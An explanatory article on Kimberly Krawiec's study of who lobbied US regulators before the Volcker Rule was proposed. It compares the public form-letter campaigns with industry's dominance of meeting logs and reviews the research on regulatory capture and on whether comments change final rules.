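# Industry dominance of comment letters and agency meetings: Krawiec's Volcker Rule study and what it warns about AI consultations

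## The Volcker Rule and how US agencies consult the public

The Volcker Rule is a US restriction on risky trading by banks. Congress passed it in 2010, after the financial crisis, as section 619 of the Dodd-Frank Act, and left five federal agencies to work out the details. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor at Duke University, studied who tried to influence those agencies before they published a draft rule, and reported the results in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer": The Sausage-Making of Financial Reform* (2013). Citizens sent thousands of letters, while banks mostly met with regulators in person. The study is relevant to government consultations about artificial intelligence because many of them also take place before any rule has been proposed.

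The misspelling in the title comes from a letter that Ronnie Endre, a member of the public, wrote to the regulators in November 2010, saying that "you big banks are at it again to screw joe the plummer". ("Joe the Plumber" was the nickname of an Ohio man who became a symbol of the ordinary worker in the 2008 presidential campaign.) The subtitle refers to the old joke that nobody should watch laws or sausages being made, which Krawiec uses to distinguish two ways of studying a reform. A scholar can compare the finished rule with some ideal version or examine what goes into making it. Krawiec did the second, partly because experts did not agree on the ideal and partly because the agencies had not yet finished the rule. The article therefore documents attempts at influence but does not settle whether they succeeded.

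### Notice and comment

Congress can authorise a federal agency to issue rules that bind the public as a statute does, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Voters do not elect the officials who write these rules, so in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 Congress gave outsiders a chance to comment on them, through a procedure called notice and comment.

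The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. According to the Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Under the Administrative Procedures*, the notice must cite the agency's legal authority and give either the terms of the rule or a description of the subjects and issues involved. Anyone may then submit comments. The agency must consider them and respond to the significant ones before it publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. A person who thinks the agency didn't follow the procedure can sue. An agency that wants to repeal the rule must go through the same steps.

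Anyone can comment, but the procedure favors knowledgeable commenters because the agency has to address the points people raise rather than count comments as votes. A thousand copies of one letter raise the same points as a single copy. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes the committee whose 1941 report laid the groundwork for the APA, which gave two reasons for letting outside groups take part: agencies need to inform themselves, and private interests need safeguards. A regulated company has a strong claim to be heard on both grounds, since it usually knows things the agency does not and has money at stake.

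The APA's notice-and-comment requirement also has gaps. It exempts military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts, agencies' internal procedures, and statements of policy and interpretation. An agency can also skip the comment stage for "good cause" if it finds that consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Sometimes it issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and invites comments afterwards. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) argue in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that the government now stretches these exceptions. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 skipped notice and comment. Without a matching figure for earlier administrations, this does not show a rise. A policy change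 at the Department of Health and Human Services is better evidence. The department had invited comment on rules about grants and benefits since 1971, although the APA did not require it, and in March 2025 it stopped promising to do so.

### Why so much happens before the proposal

In a request for information (RFI), an agency publishes questions instead of a draft rule, and people send in whatever they think useful. Because there is no proposed rule, the APA's requirements for proposed rules do not apply, and the agency need not respond to anyone or write a rule at the end. An advance notice of proposed rulemaking falls between an RFI and a proposed rule. An agency that has a rule in mind uses it to ask for views before drafting the rule. In *The Volcker Rule*, a later history of the same episode, Krawiec and Liu describe any written call for public views at this stage as unusual, though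 not unheard of.

Yet this is when agencies make many of their important decisions, partly because courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one. If an agency proposed limit A and then, after reading the comments, adopted a very different limit B, the people B hurt would have had no chance to object, because the notice gave no sign that B was coming. In 2005 a federal appeals court threw out an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on pollution monitoring because the agency had reversed itself after the comment period. In an earlier case, *Shell Oil v. EPA* (1991), the agency lost even though commenters had raised the disputed issues, because the notice had to come from the agency.

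Wagner and colleagues conclude from such cases that a rule must be "essentially in final form" when the agency proposes it. That wording is strong, since the test allows changes that a careful reader of the proposal could have foreseen. But an agency that changes too much may have to start over, so it is safer to settle the hard questions before the proposal, preferably with the parties most likely to sue. The requirement of fair notice, which exists to protect outsiders, thus encourages agencies to bargain at a stage when outsiders have no right to notice.

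Officials also need technical detail about the business they are regulating to draft a rule that will stand up in court, and the businesses have that detail. Krawiec, following Wagner and colleagues, treats early collaboration between agencies and industry as a practical necessity. If that is right, there should be heavy lobbying before the proposal and only modest changes after it, and Krawiec reports that earlier research generally finds both.

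### What section 619 forbids, and what it left open

The rule is named after Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Volcker argued that banks should not gamble while the public supports them through federal deposit insurance and access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve. With some exceptions, Section 619 therefore bars banks and their affiliates from proprietary trading (buying and selling financial instruments on their own account to profit from short-term price movements) and from owning stakes in or sponsoring hedge funds and private equity funds.

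The Obama administration at first resisted the idea, but backed it in January 2010, two days after Scott Brown, a Republican, won a Senate seat in Massachusetts amid public anger over bank bailouts. Brown's vote was then needed to pass the whole act, and according to press accounts that Krawiec cites, he used it to win concessions for Massachusetts firms. One concession lets a bank invest up to 3% of its core capital in funds that the rule otherwise bars it from investing in.

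The ban on trading posed the larger difficulty, because a permitted trade and a forbidden one can look identical on paper and differ only in motive. For example, a pension fund might want to sell 100,000 shares on a day when no buyer is at hand. A trader at a bank buys them with the bank's own money at $50, holds them for three days until a customer turns up, and sells them at $51. A second trader at the same bank has no customer in mind but expects the price to rise, and also buys 100,000 shares at $50 and sells them three days later at $51. The statute permits the first trade as market making, which means standing ready to buy and sell so that customers can trade when they want to, but forbids the second as speculation.

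The statute lists nine exceptions, and several raise this problem. Besides making markets, a bank may hedge (take one position to offset the risk of another) and underwrite (buy a company's newly issued securities to sell them on to investors). The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Study & Recommendations on Prohibitions on Proprietary Trading* (2011) describes how these activities can turn into speculation. A bank that underwrites convertible bonds (bonds that the holder can exchange for shares) may keep some of them and hedge every risk except the movement of the share price. Each step looks like a permitted activity, but the bank ends up with a bet on the shares.

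Regulators can look for patterns across many trades, since a market maker's stock should turn over quickly and earn little from rising prices, while a speculator profits mostly from those rises. But in thinly traded markets an honest market maker may have to hold a position for a long time, and some of its income will always come from price movements. The statute also lets banks build up stock to meet the "reasonably expected near term demands" of clients. Congress did not define "near term", and a security that clients will soon want is often one whose price is about to rise.

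These definitions mattered much more than the closure of openly speculative trading desks, which several banks shut soon after the law passed. Those desks had brought in only about 3% of revenue, according to an official estimate Krawiec cites, and some of their traders moved to market-making jobs. If the agencies read the exceptions broadly, banks could continue much of the old trading under a new label, but a narrow reading might stop them from serving customers who needed someone to trade with. The ban on funds had a similar flaw, because Congress had defined the funds by two exemptions in an older investment law that ordinary corporate subsidiaries also use and some risky commodity funds do not.

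### From the law to a draft

Dodd-Frank sent these questions first to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a new body of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC had six months to study how to put the Volcker Rule into effect. The five agencies then had nine months to adopt rules, but they missed that deadline by about two years.

| Date | Step | What the public could respond to |
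|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2010 | President Obama signs the Dodd-Frank Act | No formal call yet |
| 6 October to 5 November 2010 | FSOC invites written input | Questions for a study, with no draft rule |
| January 2011 | FSOC publishes its study | No formal call |
| 11 October 2011 | Four of the five agencies propose a rule | The full draft, under notice and comment |
| 14 February 2012 | The fifth agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposes the same text | The full draft, under notice and comment |
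| 10 December 2013 | All five agencies adopt the final rule | Comment period over |

Krawiec covers the pre-proposal stage, which runs from the first of these dates to 11 October 2011. The letters in the study answer FSOC's call of October 2010, officially headed "Notice and Request for Information". FSOC was gathering material for a report, though many of the writers may have thought they were commenting on a proposed rule. The agencies had to consider the report's recommendations when they drafted the rule, but they had no duty to answer the letters. Formally, a letter could influence the rule only through the report, although the same agencies sat on the council and their staff could read the letters.

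The questions were difficult for anyone outside finance. One was about the timing problems that would arise when banks had to sell assets with no ready market. Lawyers quickly saw an opportunity for the affected firms. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Seeks Public Comments and Input for Volcker Rule* (2010), a client note on the legal news site Mondaq, told them that they now had a chance to "help shape the regulators' early thinking".

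### The meeting logs

Comment letters are only part of the evidence, because firms can also talk to officials. The APA does not generally require an agency to disclose conversations held before it publishes a proposal, so researchers have had little information about them for most rules.

Several agencies volunteered to make their Dodd-Frank meetings more open than usual. The Congressional Research Service's *Rulemaking Requirements and Authorities in the Dodd-Frank Act* describes their plans in the autumn of 2010. The Federal Reserve planned for its staff to record every meeting with private-sector representatives about the new rules and post summaries online. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said they would try to meet any interested party who asked. By early October, the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government group, had used the new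 records to count 192 meetings on all Dodd-Frank matters at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission alone. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had each attended 16 of them.

Krawiec was the first to analyse these records systematically. Each log gives the date and form of a meeting and names the people present and their employers. The Federal Reserve often summarised the visitors' arguments, while other entries record only that the parties discussed the Volcker Rule. Krawiec used five sets of logs, none of them from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and was one of the five agencies writing the rule. That office told reporters in 2010 that it planned no change in its practices. The count may therefore omit meetings that banks held with that office alone.

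## What Krawiec found in the letters and the meeting logs

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) had received more than 8,000 letters when its call for input closed on 5 November 2010. Most US rulemakings attract a handful of comments, largely from businesses and their lawyers, and only a few controversial ones attract thousands. FSOC set aside about 6,550 of the letters as copies of one text and did not publish them. Its study described the other 1,450 or so as "individual perspectives" from market participants, Congress and the public. Krawiec and three research assistants read and sorted these by hand, and found that more than half were also copies of the text FSOC had set aside.

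### The form letter

Three groups organised the campaign behind it: Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group; U.S. PIRG, a federation of state public interest groups; and Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of consumer and labor organisations. Their members received a 244-word sample comment, with instructions for pasting it into the government's website and writing "PUBLIC CITIZEN MEMBER" in the box for their organisation. Members could edit the text or add their own view of the crisis.

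Enough people altered the form letter that FSOC's sorting missed hundreds of copies. Krawiec explained in *Dodd-Frank By The Numbers* (2011), a series of blog posts with early results, that some people opened with a hardship they had suffered and others kept only the list of demands. After she removed duplicate postings, 1,374 letters remained, of which 766 followed the form. Adding the 6,550 that FSOC had already set aside gives 7,316 copies, or 91% of the 8,000.

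Krawiec never saw the 6,550 letters, so she inferred where they came from using the copies she could see. People at the campaign groups confirmed her conclusion. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Position Statement on FSOC Volcker Rule Study* (2011) gives a similar number, reporting that over 6,500 people commented through its member groups.

Senders of the form letter demanded that regulators not let the exceptions "swallow the rule". They also wanted banks barred from rescuing hedge funds, as Bear Stearns had done at a cost of $3 billion after investing only $35 million in one, and from betting against their own customers. The first demand involved a definite position on the hardest question in the statute, because the senders went on to say that any bank profiting from "swings in prices" was doing forbidden trading. Applied literally, that would outlaw a good deal of market making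 as well. The form letter therefore had content, but FSOC needed to read it only once, and it offered no test for telling market making from forbidden trading.

In a later post in *Dodd-Frank By The Numbers*, Krawiec still called the campaign "an astonishing campaign victory" for public interest groups, given that the average consumer probably has no idea what proprietary trading is. Americans for Financial Reform, one of the organisers, cited the over 5,000 comments from citizens in its own letter to FSOC as proof of the issue's "high public visibility".

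When the agencies proposed the rule in 2011, they mentioned approximately 8,000 comments from the public, including members of Congress, trade associations, banks, consumer groups and individuals. They did not say in that description that nine in ten letters were copies of one text calling for a strict rule. A review of Krawiec's draft, published on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, says the agencies' description gives a very different picture from hers.

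The groups campaigned again, on a larger scale, once there was a proposal to comment on. Public Citizen's online campaign produced more than 15,700 of some 17,000 comments, according to Claypool and Naylor's *In record numbers, public citizens call for strong Volcker Rule*. Krawiec and Liu later coded the letters from that round and counted 18,450, only 381 of them unique. A few businesses had also used form letters, with 20 from insurers following one template and 10 from venture capital firms following another.

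### Short letters and long ones

Krawiec's counts for the first round are below. The average and total for the form letters come from subtracting her other figures.

| Who wrote | Letters | Average words | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using the form | 766 | 255 | 195,257 |
| Individuals not using the form | 515 | 86 | 44,290 |
| Industry trade groups | 26 | 4,027 | 104,702 |
| Asset managers | 16 | 2,055 | 32,880 |
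| Public interest, research, advocacy and labor groups | 14 | 3,465 | 48,508 |
| Academics and public intellectuals | 12 | 1,522 | 18,264 |
| Insurance companies and employee benefits | 10 | 2,761 | 27,610 |
| Financial institutions | 8 | 3,852 | 30,816 |
| Members of Congress | 7 | 2,651 | 18,557 |

Individuals thus wrote 1,281 of the 1,374 letters, or 93%. About 60% of the individuals' letters used the form. Krawiec puts this figure at nearly 56%, but that is the form's share of all the coded letters.

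Roughly half of the 515 people who did not use the form wrote fewer than 50 words, and one wrote only "regulate". Most of the 515 were furious with the banks, and many with politicians too. They called bankers hogs and criminals and asked why nobody had arrested them. One of the more elaborate letters told officials to expect "gale force threats, bribes, and deceptions" from the banks, and to ignore the prospect of well-paid jobs there. Krawiec found almost no advice on how to interpret the rule, and little sign that the writers knew what proprietary trading was. Several of the letters she quotes name Public Citizen as the writer's organisation, so the campaign probably prompted some of these letters too, and the 91% figure may understate the campaign's reach.

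The industry letters were careful legal documents that cited statutes and cases and often included data. The longest, at 19,500 words, came from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, and was almost half as long as all 515 of those individual letters put together. SIFMA wrote separately on the two halves of the rule. In Mondo Visione's *SIFMA Submits Comments Seeking Clarity And Specificity On Volcker Rule Implementation* (2010), a press release on a financial news site, SIFMA's president asked regulators to proceed "carefully and surgically" and to preserve market making. In its letter on funds, *Comment Letter on the Portion of Study Related to Hedge Funds* (2010), SIFMA complained that the definitions Congress had borrowed from the older investment law covered many entities Congress had never thought of as hedge funds. It expected the agencies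 to exclude those entities.

Other requests were just as specific. The Financial Stability Oversight Council seldom named the commenters it summarised, but many of the points seem to have come from firms that would have to comply. Some commenters wanted banks to be able to hedge a whole portfolio at once instead of matching each hedge to a single trade. Others asked for more time to leave funds whose contracts could run for 15 years or longer. Another proposal was a "circuit breaker" that would relax the rule when markets came under stress.

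Public interest, research, advocacy and labor groups also wrote detailed letters, averaging 3,465 words compared with the banks' 3,852. But they sent only 14 letters, while industry sent 60. It is less clear how much FSOC learned from the extra industry letters, because Krawiec found that firms in the same line of business made much the same arguments with much the same evidence.

### Who met the regulators

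The proportions are reversed in the meeting logs. Krawiec counted 450 entries on the Volcker Rule from July 2010 to 11 October 2011. Financial institutions made up 351 of them, the law firms representing them 35, and trade associations, lobbyists and policy advisers 33. (Her text gives 32 for the last group, but her table adds up to 33.) Together, these groups account for 419 entries, or 93.1%.

Of the other 31 entries, 19 are for public interest, labor and research groups, and unions account for nearly 40% of those 19. The remaining 12 are for Paul Volcker and the rule's two Senate sponsors, Jeff Merkley and Carl Levin, or their staffs. JPMorgan Chase alone has 27 entries, almost as many as all of these combined, followed by Goldman Sachs with 22 and Morgan Stanley with 19. Krawiec and Liu point out that private citizens, who had sent nearly all the letters, do not appear in the logs.

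Some figures still in circulation come from Krawiec's earlier post on the meeting logs, *Dodd-Frank By The Numbers*, which reported 265 industry entries and 18 for everyone else in July 2011. She had stopped collecting on 5 July, three months before the proposal, and some agencies were slow to post their records. The ratio barely changed, from almost 15 to 1 in the post to between 13 and 14 to 1 in the article.

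The 93% is best described as the share of log entries from affected businesses and their representatives, a much broader group than Wall Street banks. Krawiec's "financial institutions" category includes asset managers and insurers, and dozens of the firms on her list appear only once. When Krawiec and Liu sorted the same logs into finer categories, they put 250 of 448 entries, or 56%, under financial institutions in the narrower sense. Asset managers had 64 entries, insurers 23 and non-financial companies 12.

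Some visitors also had better access than others. Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, met the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Mary Schapiro, and two of her senior staff on 9 March 2011, with no other firm present. When SIFMA and another trade group discussed the Volcker Rule and other parts of Dodd-Frank with regulators in August 2010, 53 officials attended. Four unions shared one meeting with two SEC officials that October, which Schapiro did not attend.

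When a log entry gave only the subject of a meeting, Krawiec inferred what participants had said from their organisations' comment letters and from who else attended. Someone who came with Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, for example, was unlikely to be asking for a strict rule. The industry visitors had different concerns, but nearly all of them wanted to know how the rule applied to their own business and hoped that it did not.

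### A more united industry than expected

A rule that hurts one part of an industry often helps another, and officials can learn a lot when the two sides argue. Krawiec thought this might happen with the Volcker Rule. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks, so they stood to gain from the rule's ban on proprietary trading by banks. But banks also invested in hedge funds and private equity funds, and the other half of the rule threatened that investment. The funds and their trade groups concentrated on this threat. They warned of damage to their business, asked for delays, and argued for a narrow reading that would let banks go on investing.

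Large investors such as pension funds hardly took part. Merkley and Levin had promoted the rule partly as a way to protect banks' customers, whose interests can conflict with those of a bank that trades for itself, so these investors, as the biggest customers, had a reason to defend it. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents many of them, sent a supportive letter of fewer than 300 words and met regulators about other parts of Dodd-Frank but not this one. TIAA-CREF, a large manager of retirement savings, met the Federal Reserve about the rule, but they discussed how the restrictions would apply to insurance companies.

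This finding rests on more inference than the counts do. A hedge fund that liked the ban could have kept quiet, and in the logs its silence would look the same as agreement with the banks. Krawiec leaves open whether the big investors expected little benefit from the rule or just saw no need to get involved so early. Either way, the records show hardly anyone in finance pressing officials for a strict rule.

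### How the answer depends on the measure

Industry clearly did not dominate the comments by number of letters, though the study is commonly summarized as saying it did. The calculations below, made from Krawiec's tables, show how much industry's share depends on the measure used. For the letters, "industry" means trade groups, asset managers, financial institutions, and the insurance and employee benefits category.

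| What is counted | Industry | Total | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters received | 60 | about 8,000 | under 1% |
| Letters Krawiec coded | 60 | 1,374 | 4.4% |
| Coded letters not using the form | 60 | 608 | 9.9% |
| Words in all coded letters | 196,008 | 520,884 | 37.6% |
| Words in coded letters not using the form | 196,008 | 325,627 | 60.2% |
| Entries in the meeting logs | 419 | 450 | 93.1% |

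The word counts depend especially on how form letters are counted. Including the 6,550 unpublished copies, at 244 words each, would cut industry's share of the words to about 9%. There are good reasons to leave the copies out, but industry letters also repeated one another's arguments in different words, and Krawiec did not measure how much would remain without that repetition. The 60% is industry's share of the text and probably overstates its share of the distinct ideas.

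The common summary fits the later round better. After the agencies published their proposal, letters from financial institutions rose from 8 to 44 and those from trade groups from 26 to 102, while individuals' letters outside the form campaigns fell from 515 to 64. Companies, trade groups, law firms and lobbyists wrote 228 of the 381 unique letters, or 60%, as calculated from Krawiec and Liu's figures. Public interest groups' share of the meeting entries rose from 4.2% to 11.4%. Before the proposal, the financial industry had relied more on meetings and less on letters, and officials had met a narrower range of people.

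### Entries are not meetings

The 93% is based on counting each organisation's attendance separately, so one meeting can produce many entries. On 7 April 2011 SIFMA took representatives of 27 financial institutions to see Schapiro, which accounts for 27 of the 351 entries for financial institutions. Lawyers also add to the total, since they usually came with their clients and Krawiec counts them separately. A bank that brings its law firm and its trade association to a meeting generates three entries. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Duke Law School's Kim Krawiec and the Sausage Making of Financial Reform*, based on a 2013 interview with her, refers to "450 meetings" rather than attendances.

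Group meetings also inflate the figures for public interest groups and unions. Four of their five SEC entries come from the unions' shared meeting, and all their entries at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) come from one meeting on 16 March 2011.

The CFTC's own log, *XXVIII. Volcker Rule*, shows how industry's share at one agency changes depending on whether meetings or organisations are counted. Between the signing of the act and the proposal, the log lists 13 meetings on the rule, 12 of them with a named visitor. Industry attended 10 of the 12, or 83%. Counting the organisations named in the log instead gives industry 23 of 25, or 92%. At one meeting, the agency saw eleven organisations: nine banks, SIFMA and the law firm Davis Polk. Even the 83% may overstate industry's share, because three of the ten industry meetings were with the French bank BNP Paribas, at noon, one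 o'clock and two o'clock on the same day. These numbers are too small to correct Krawiec's total, but they suggest that counting separate meetings would give a somewhat lower, though still very large, share.

A bigger count supports this. Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks' three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* (2013) covers three years of meeting logs from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the CFTC, and counts the meetings each kind of group attended. Groups in favor of reform attended about 9% of those on the Volcker Rule. The report also counts how often each organisation came alone, on any Dodd-Frank subject. Goldman Sachs came alone to 71 of its 222 meetings (32%), JPMorgan to 67 of 207 (32%) and Americans for Financial Reform to 16 of 43 (37%). For the most active organisations, at least, group meetings do not seem to have inflated one side's total much more than the other's.

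The balance also varied between agencies. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Big banks dominate Dodd-Frank meetings with regulators* (2012), the 20 banks and banking associations that spent the most on lobbying had 57 discussions of the Volcker Rule at the Treasury in the first two years, while reform groups had 10. At the Federal Reserve, the same banks and associations had 393 meetings on all Dodd-Frank subjects, compared with 17 for reform groups.

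Both Sunlight counts leave out the SEC, whose logs did not clearly separate Dodd-Frank meetings from others, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, whose records looked incomplete. Krawiec used the logs of both agencies, so her total may have the same problems. The Sunlight Foundation also found that agencies sometimes posted meetings late and officials sometimes failed to report them until someone noticed. It concluded that, if anything, the logs may undercount meetings with financial institutions.

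## When participation becomes influence or capture

Letter counts and meeting logs show who took part in a consultation, but not whether anyone changed the outcome. Krawiec left that question "for another day". Claims that banks shaped the rule or captured their regulators need evidence beyond the 93% figure.

Influence is a change in the government's decision that would not have happened without the participant. To prove it, a researcher needs some idea of what officials would otherwise have done. Suppose a bank asks regulators to let market makers hold stock for 60 days, and the final rule allows 60 days. The regulators may have chosen 60 days because the bank asked, or they may have settled on it beforehand. The bank may even have heard of their plan before making its request. An earlier draft with a 30-day limit would strengthen the case for influence, though others might have asked for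 the same change.

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than influence. It means that an industry, by its own efforts, has steered regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to show both that the industry influenced the regulation and that this influence harmed the public. A bank that points out a mistake in a draft formula influences the rule but may leave everyone better off.

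The political scientist Daniel Carpenter complains in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that scholars often skip these steps. They infer capture when a rule matches what an industry wanted, but the match could have other causes. The public may want the same thing, or officials may have good reasons to give some firms' circumstances extra weight.

Carpenter also edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) with the historian David Moss. They call capture a real threat but show how thin the evidence for a famous case can be. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, because it would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although Olney was only predicting what the commission would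 do.

### Capture by information

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, defines information capture as control over a regulator's decisions gained through excessive information and the burden of dealing with it. In her account, an industry can gain control this way without corrupt or sympathetic officials.

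An agency must consider every comment it receives, and the law doesn't limit the length or quality of what people submit. Commenters therefore have good reason to raise every possible issue at length. Companies with money and a lot at stake send letters, data and follow-up memos, and later petitions and notices of appeal, and agency staff cannot set any of this aside. As the record grows longer and more technical, smaller groups no longer have the resources to read it, and they drop out. Nobody is then left to point out which of the companies' claims are weak or irrelevant, and the rule gradually shifts in the companies' favor.

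Wagner argues that information capture can happen even if officials are determined to resist it and the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. That makes it hard to test for, because researchers cannot look for bribes or bad motives. They would have to show that the volume of material drove other groups away and that the rule changed as a result.

Wagner's account only partly fits the early Volcker letters, since industry sent few of them and nobody was required to answer them. It fits the meetings better, since they took up officials' time and reform groups attended few. But Krawiec did not measure whether reform groups stayed away because they could not keep up.

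### Do comments and meetings change rules?

Wagner and colleagues looked for effects of this kind in 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from industry. They chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting gifts, job offers and cozy relationships. If its rules still favored industry, the procedure was a more likely cause than the staff.

Before the EPA proposed a rule, it had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. During the comment period, industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules.

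To measure influence, law students read the EPA's explanation of each final rule and recorded how the agency had responded to the significant comments. The EPA made about 13 changes per rule, and 83% of them weakened the rule. Rules with more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 would be a perfect match). The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

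This is good evidence that comments matter, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The students often disagreed about how to classify changes and could not reliably tell large ones from small ones. Because the EPA seldom named the commenters, the researchers assumed that every weakening change came from industry. A badly drafted rule might also attract more industry comments and need more corrections, which would produce the same correlation without undue influence.

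Wagner and colleagues could not measure the effect of the 84 early contacts. Industry was often involved before the EPA had written a first draft, so the researchers had no earlier text to compare with the proposal. Their counts also leave out one kind of pressure from public interest groups, which had pressed the EPA about the timetable for most of these rules but not about their content.

The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee studied the early contacts in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012), combining government documents with a telephone survey of 133 interested parties across 19 rules at seven transport-related agencies. She found that private conversations before a proposal sometimes changed a rule, even after she allowed for more public kinds of lobbying. She also found suggestive evidence that such conversations helped to stop some rules altogether, and a study that compares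 proposed rules with final ones would miss those cases. But all 19 rules began with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which agencies seldom use, so the results may not apply to ordinary rules.

Other research suggests that business has more success than its opponents. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee reported in 2006 that business sent over 57% of the comments on a sample of rules from four agencies, while public interest groups sent 6%. They also found that business had more influence on the final rules. In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), Haeder and Yackee studied more than 1,500 regulations reviewed by the White House budget office. A rule was more likely to change during the review if only business groups lobbied, but not if only public interest groups did. The agencies that wrote the Volcker Rule were not subject to this review at the time, so the result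 applies to them only by analogy.

Lobbyists also seem to have more influence when they agree. Krawiec cites a 2012 study by David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee, which found that lobbying has a measurable effect on final rules when the groups largely agree. The financial industry's near-unanimity on the Volcker Rule is therefore important. However, Maraam Dwidar, whose work appears in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, finds that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisations. Banks, insurers and hedge funds may be too similar to get that advantage.

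The evidence on business influence is mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes that early studies found little evidence of disproportionate business influence, and that recent computer analyses of large numbers of comments find at best weak links between what people request and what final rules contain. It also describes Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to build a record they could defend in court. Researchers therefore cannot treat a citation as a sign of influence. Because the figure is a share of citations, it also doesn't measure how often comments succeed.

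### The Volcker Rule after the proposal

A draft of the Volcker Rule was available from October 2011 and could be compared with the final text. Krawiec planned to study the later stages by comparing letters and meetings with changes in the rule. She and Liu later published figures on the second round of letters and meetings, which extend the record of participation, but we cannot tell from these counts which changes the participants caused.

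Besides the thousands of form letters, the second round drew a detailed attack on the industry's position from Occupy the SEC, a working group of the Occupy Wall Street protest movement whose members included traders, analysts and compliance officers. According to The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule*, the group met twice a week for months to go through the 298-page proposal line by line. Its letter was 325 pages long. SIFMA sent five letters, the longest of which was 173 pages.

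One of the group's main concerns was repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a firm sells a security and agrees to buy it back later at a set price, so the deal works like a loan with the security as collateral. The draft exempted repos from the trading ban, and the group feared that banks would use them to speculate. In another letter in April 2012, Occupy the SEC pointed to MF Global, a brokerage that had collapsed the previous autumn. In its final week, the firm had to find more than $200 million in extra collateral for government bonds it had financed through repos. The group wanted the rule to state that the exemption covered only the repo itself, not the securities behind it.

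Occupy the SEC had also read the industry's letters and argued against specific requests in them, such as an exemption for certain exchange-traded funds. For the markets that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises, the group proposed to count someone as a market maker only if they had to quote buy and sell prices continuously on an open electronic platform. That gave regulators the clear test that Public Citizen's first form letter had lacked. The test would probably also have ruled out much legitimate market making in products that do not trade on such platforms.

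The final rule of December 2013 was looser than the draft in some places and stricter in others. The agencies dropped a condition that market makers earn their money mainly from fees and spreads instead of price movements. They required banks to report 7 trading measurements instead of 17, and allowed some trading in foreign government bonds. They also excluded wholly owned subsidiaries and joint ventures from the definition of a fund, which dealt with part of SIFMA's complaint from 2010, and kept an exemption for repos. But they required banks to show through analysis that each hedge would offset a specific risk, and the chief executives of the larger banks had to attest every year that a compliance program was in place.

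More of these changes favored the industry than its critics, but counting them is a poor way to measure influence because they differ so much in importance. Some also have other explanations. In 2012, after the main comment period had closed, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades it had described as hedges, which gave regulators a reason to tighten the hedging rules regardless of the letters. Foreign governments, including those of Japan and Canada, had joined the banks in objecting to the limits on trading those governments' bonds. The agencies cited Occupy the SEC repeatedly in explaining the final rule, so officials evidently read its letter, but Love's results give reason not to infer more than that.

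The rule continued to change after 2013. Congress exempted most small banks in 2018, and the agencies relaxed the trading provisions in 2019 and the fund provisions in 2020. The industry had long wanted a looser rule, but a new administration that favored deregulation had also taken office. When agencies issue a final rule, it may therefore be too early to judge who won. Wagner and colleagues found that the EPA had revised about 70% of its air pollution rules at least once after finishing them, usually without asking for comments again.

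### The case for listening to industry

Much of industry's dominance has an innocent explanation. Agencies need technical facts, and an EPA official quoted by Wagner and colleagues said that without industry's help the agency would write "ridiculous" rules, because its staff did not fully understand what they were regulating. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues describe, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Banks also had a stronger reason to take part than individual citizens did, because a single definition in the Volcker Rule could close a bank's trading desk, while the benefit to any one citizen was small and uncertain. Banks would probably have sought most of the meetings even if officials had treated everyone fairly.

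Short, angry letters can be useful too. Krawiec suggests that they may have affected the council's view of how much the public cared. Thousands of letters may also have given Senators Merkley and Levin more reason to keep meeting regulators about the Volcker Rule. That could matter because another study by Susan Webb Yackee, which Krawiec cites, found that interest groups have less influence over a final rule when Congress pays more attention to it.

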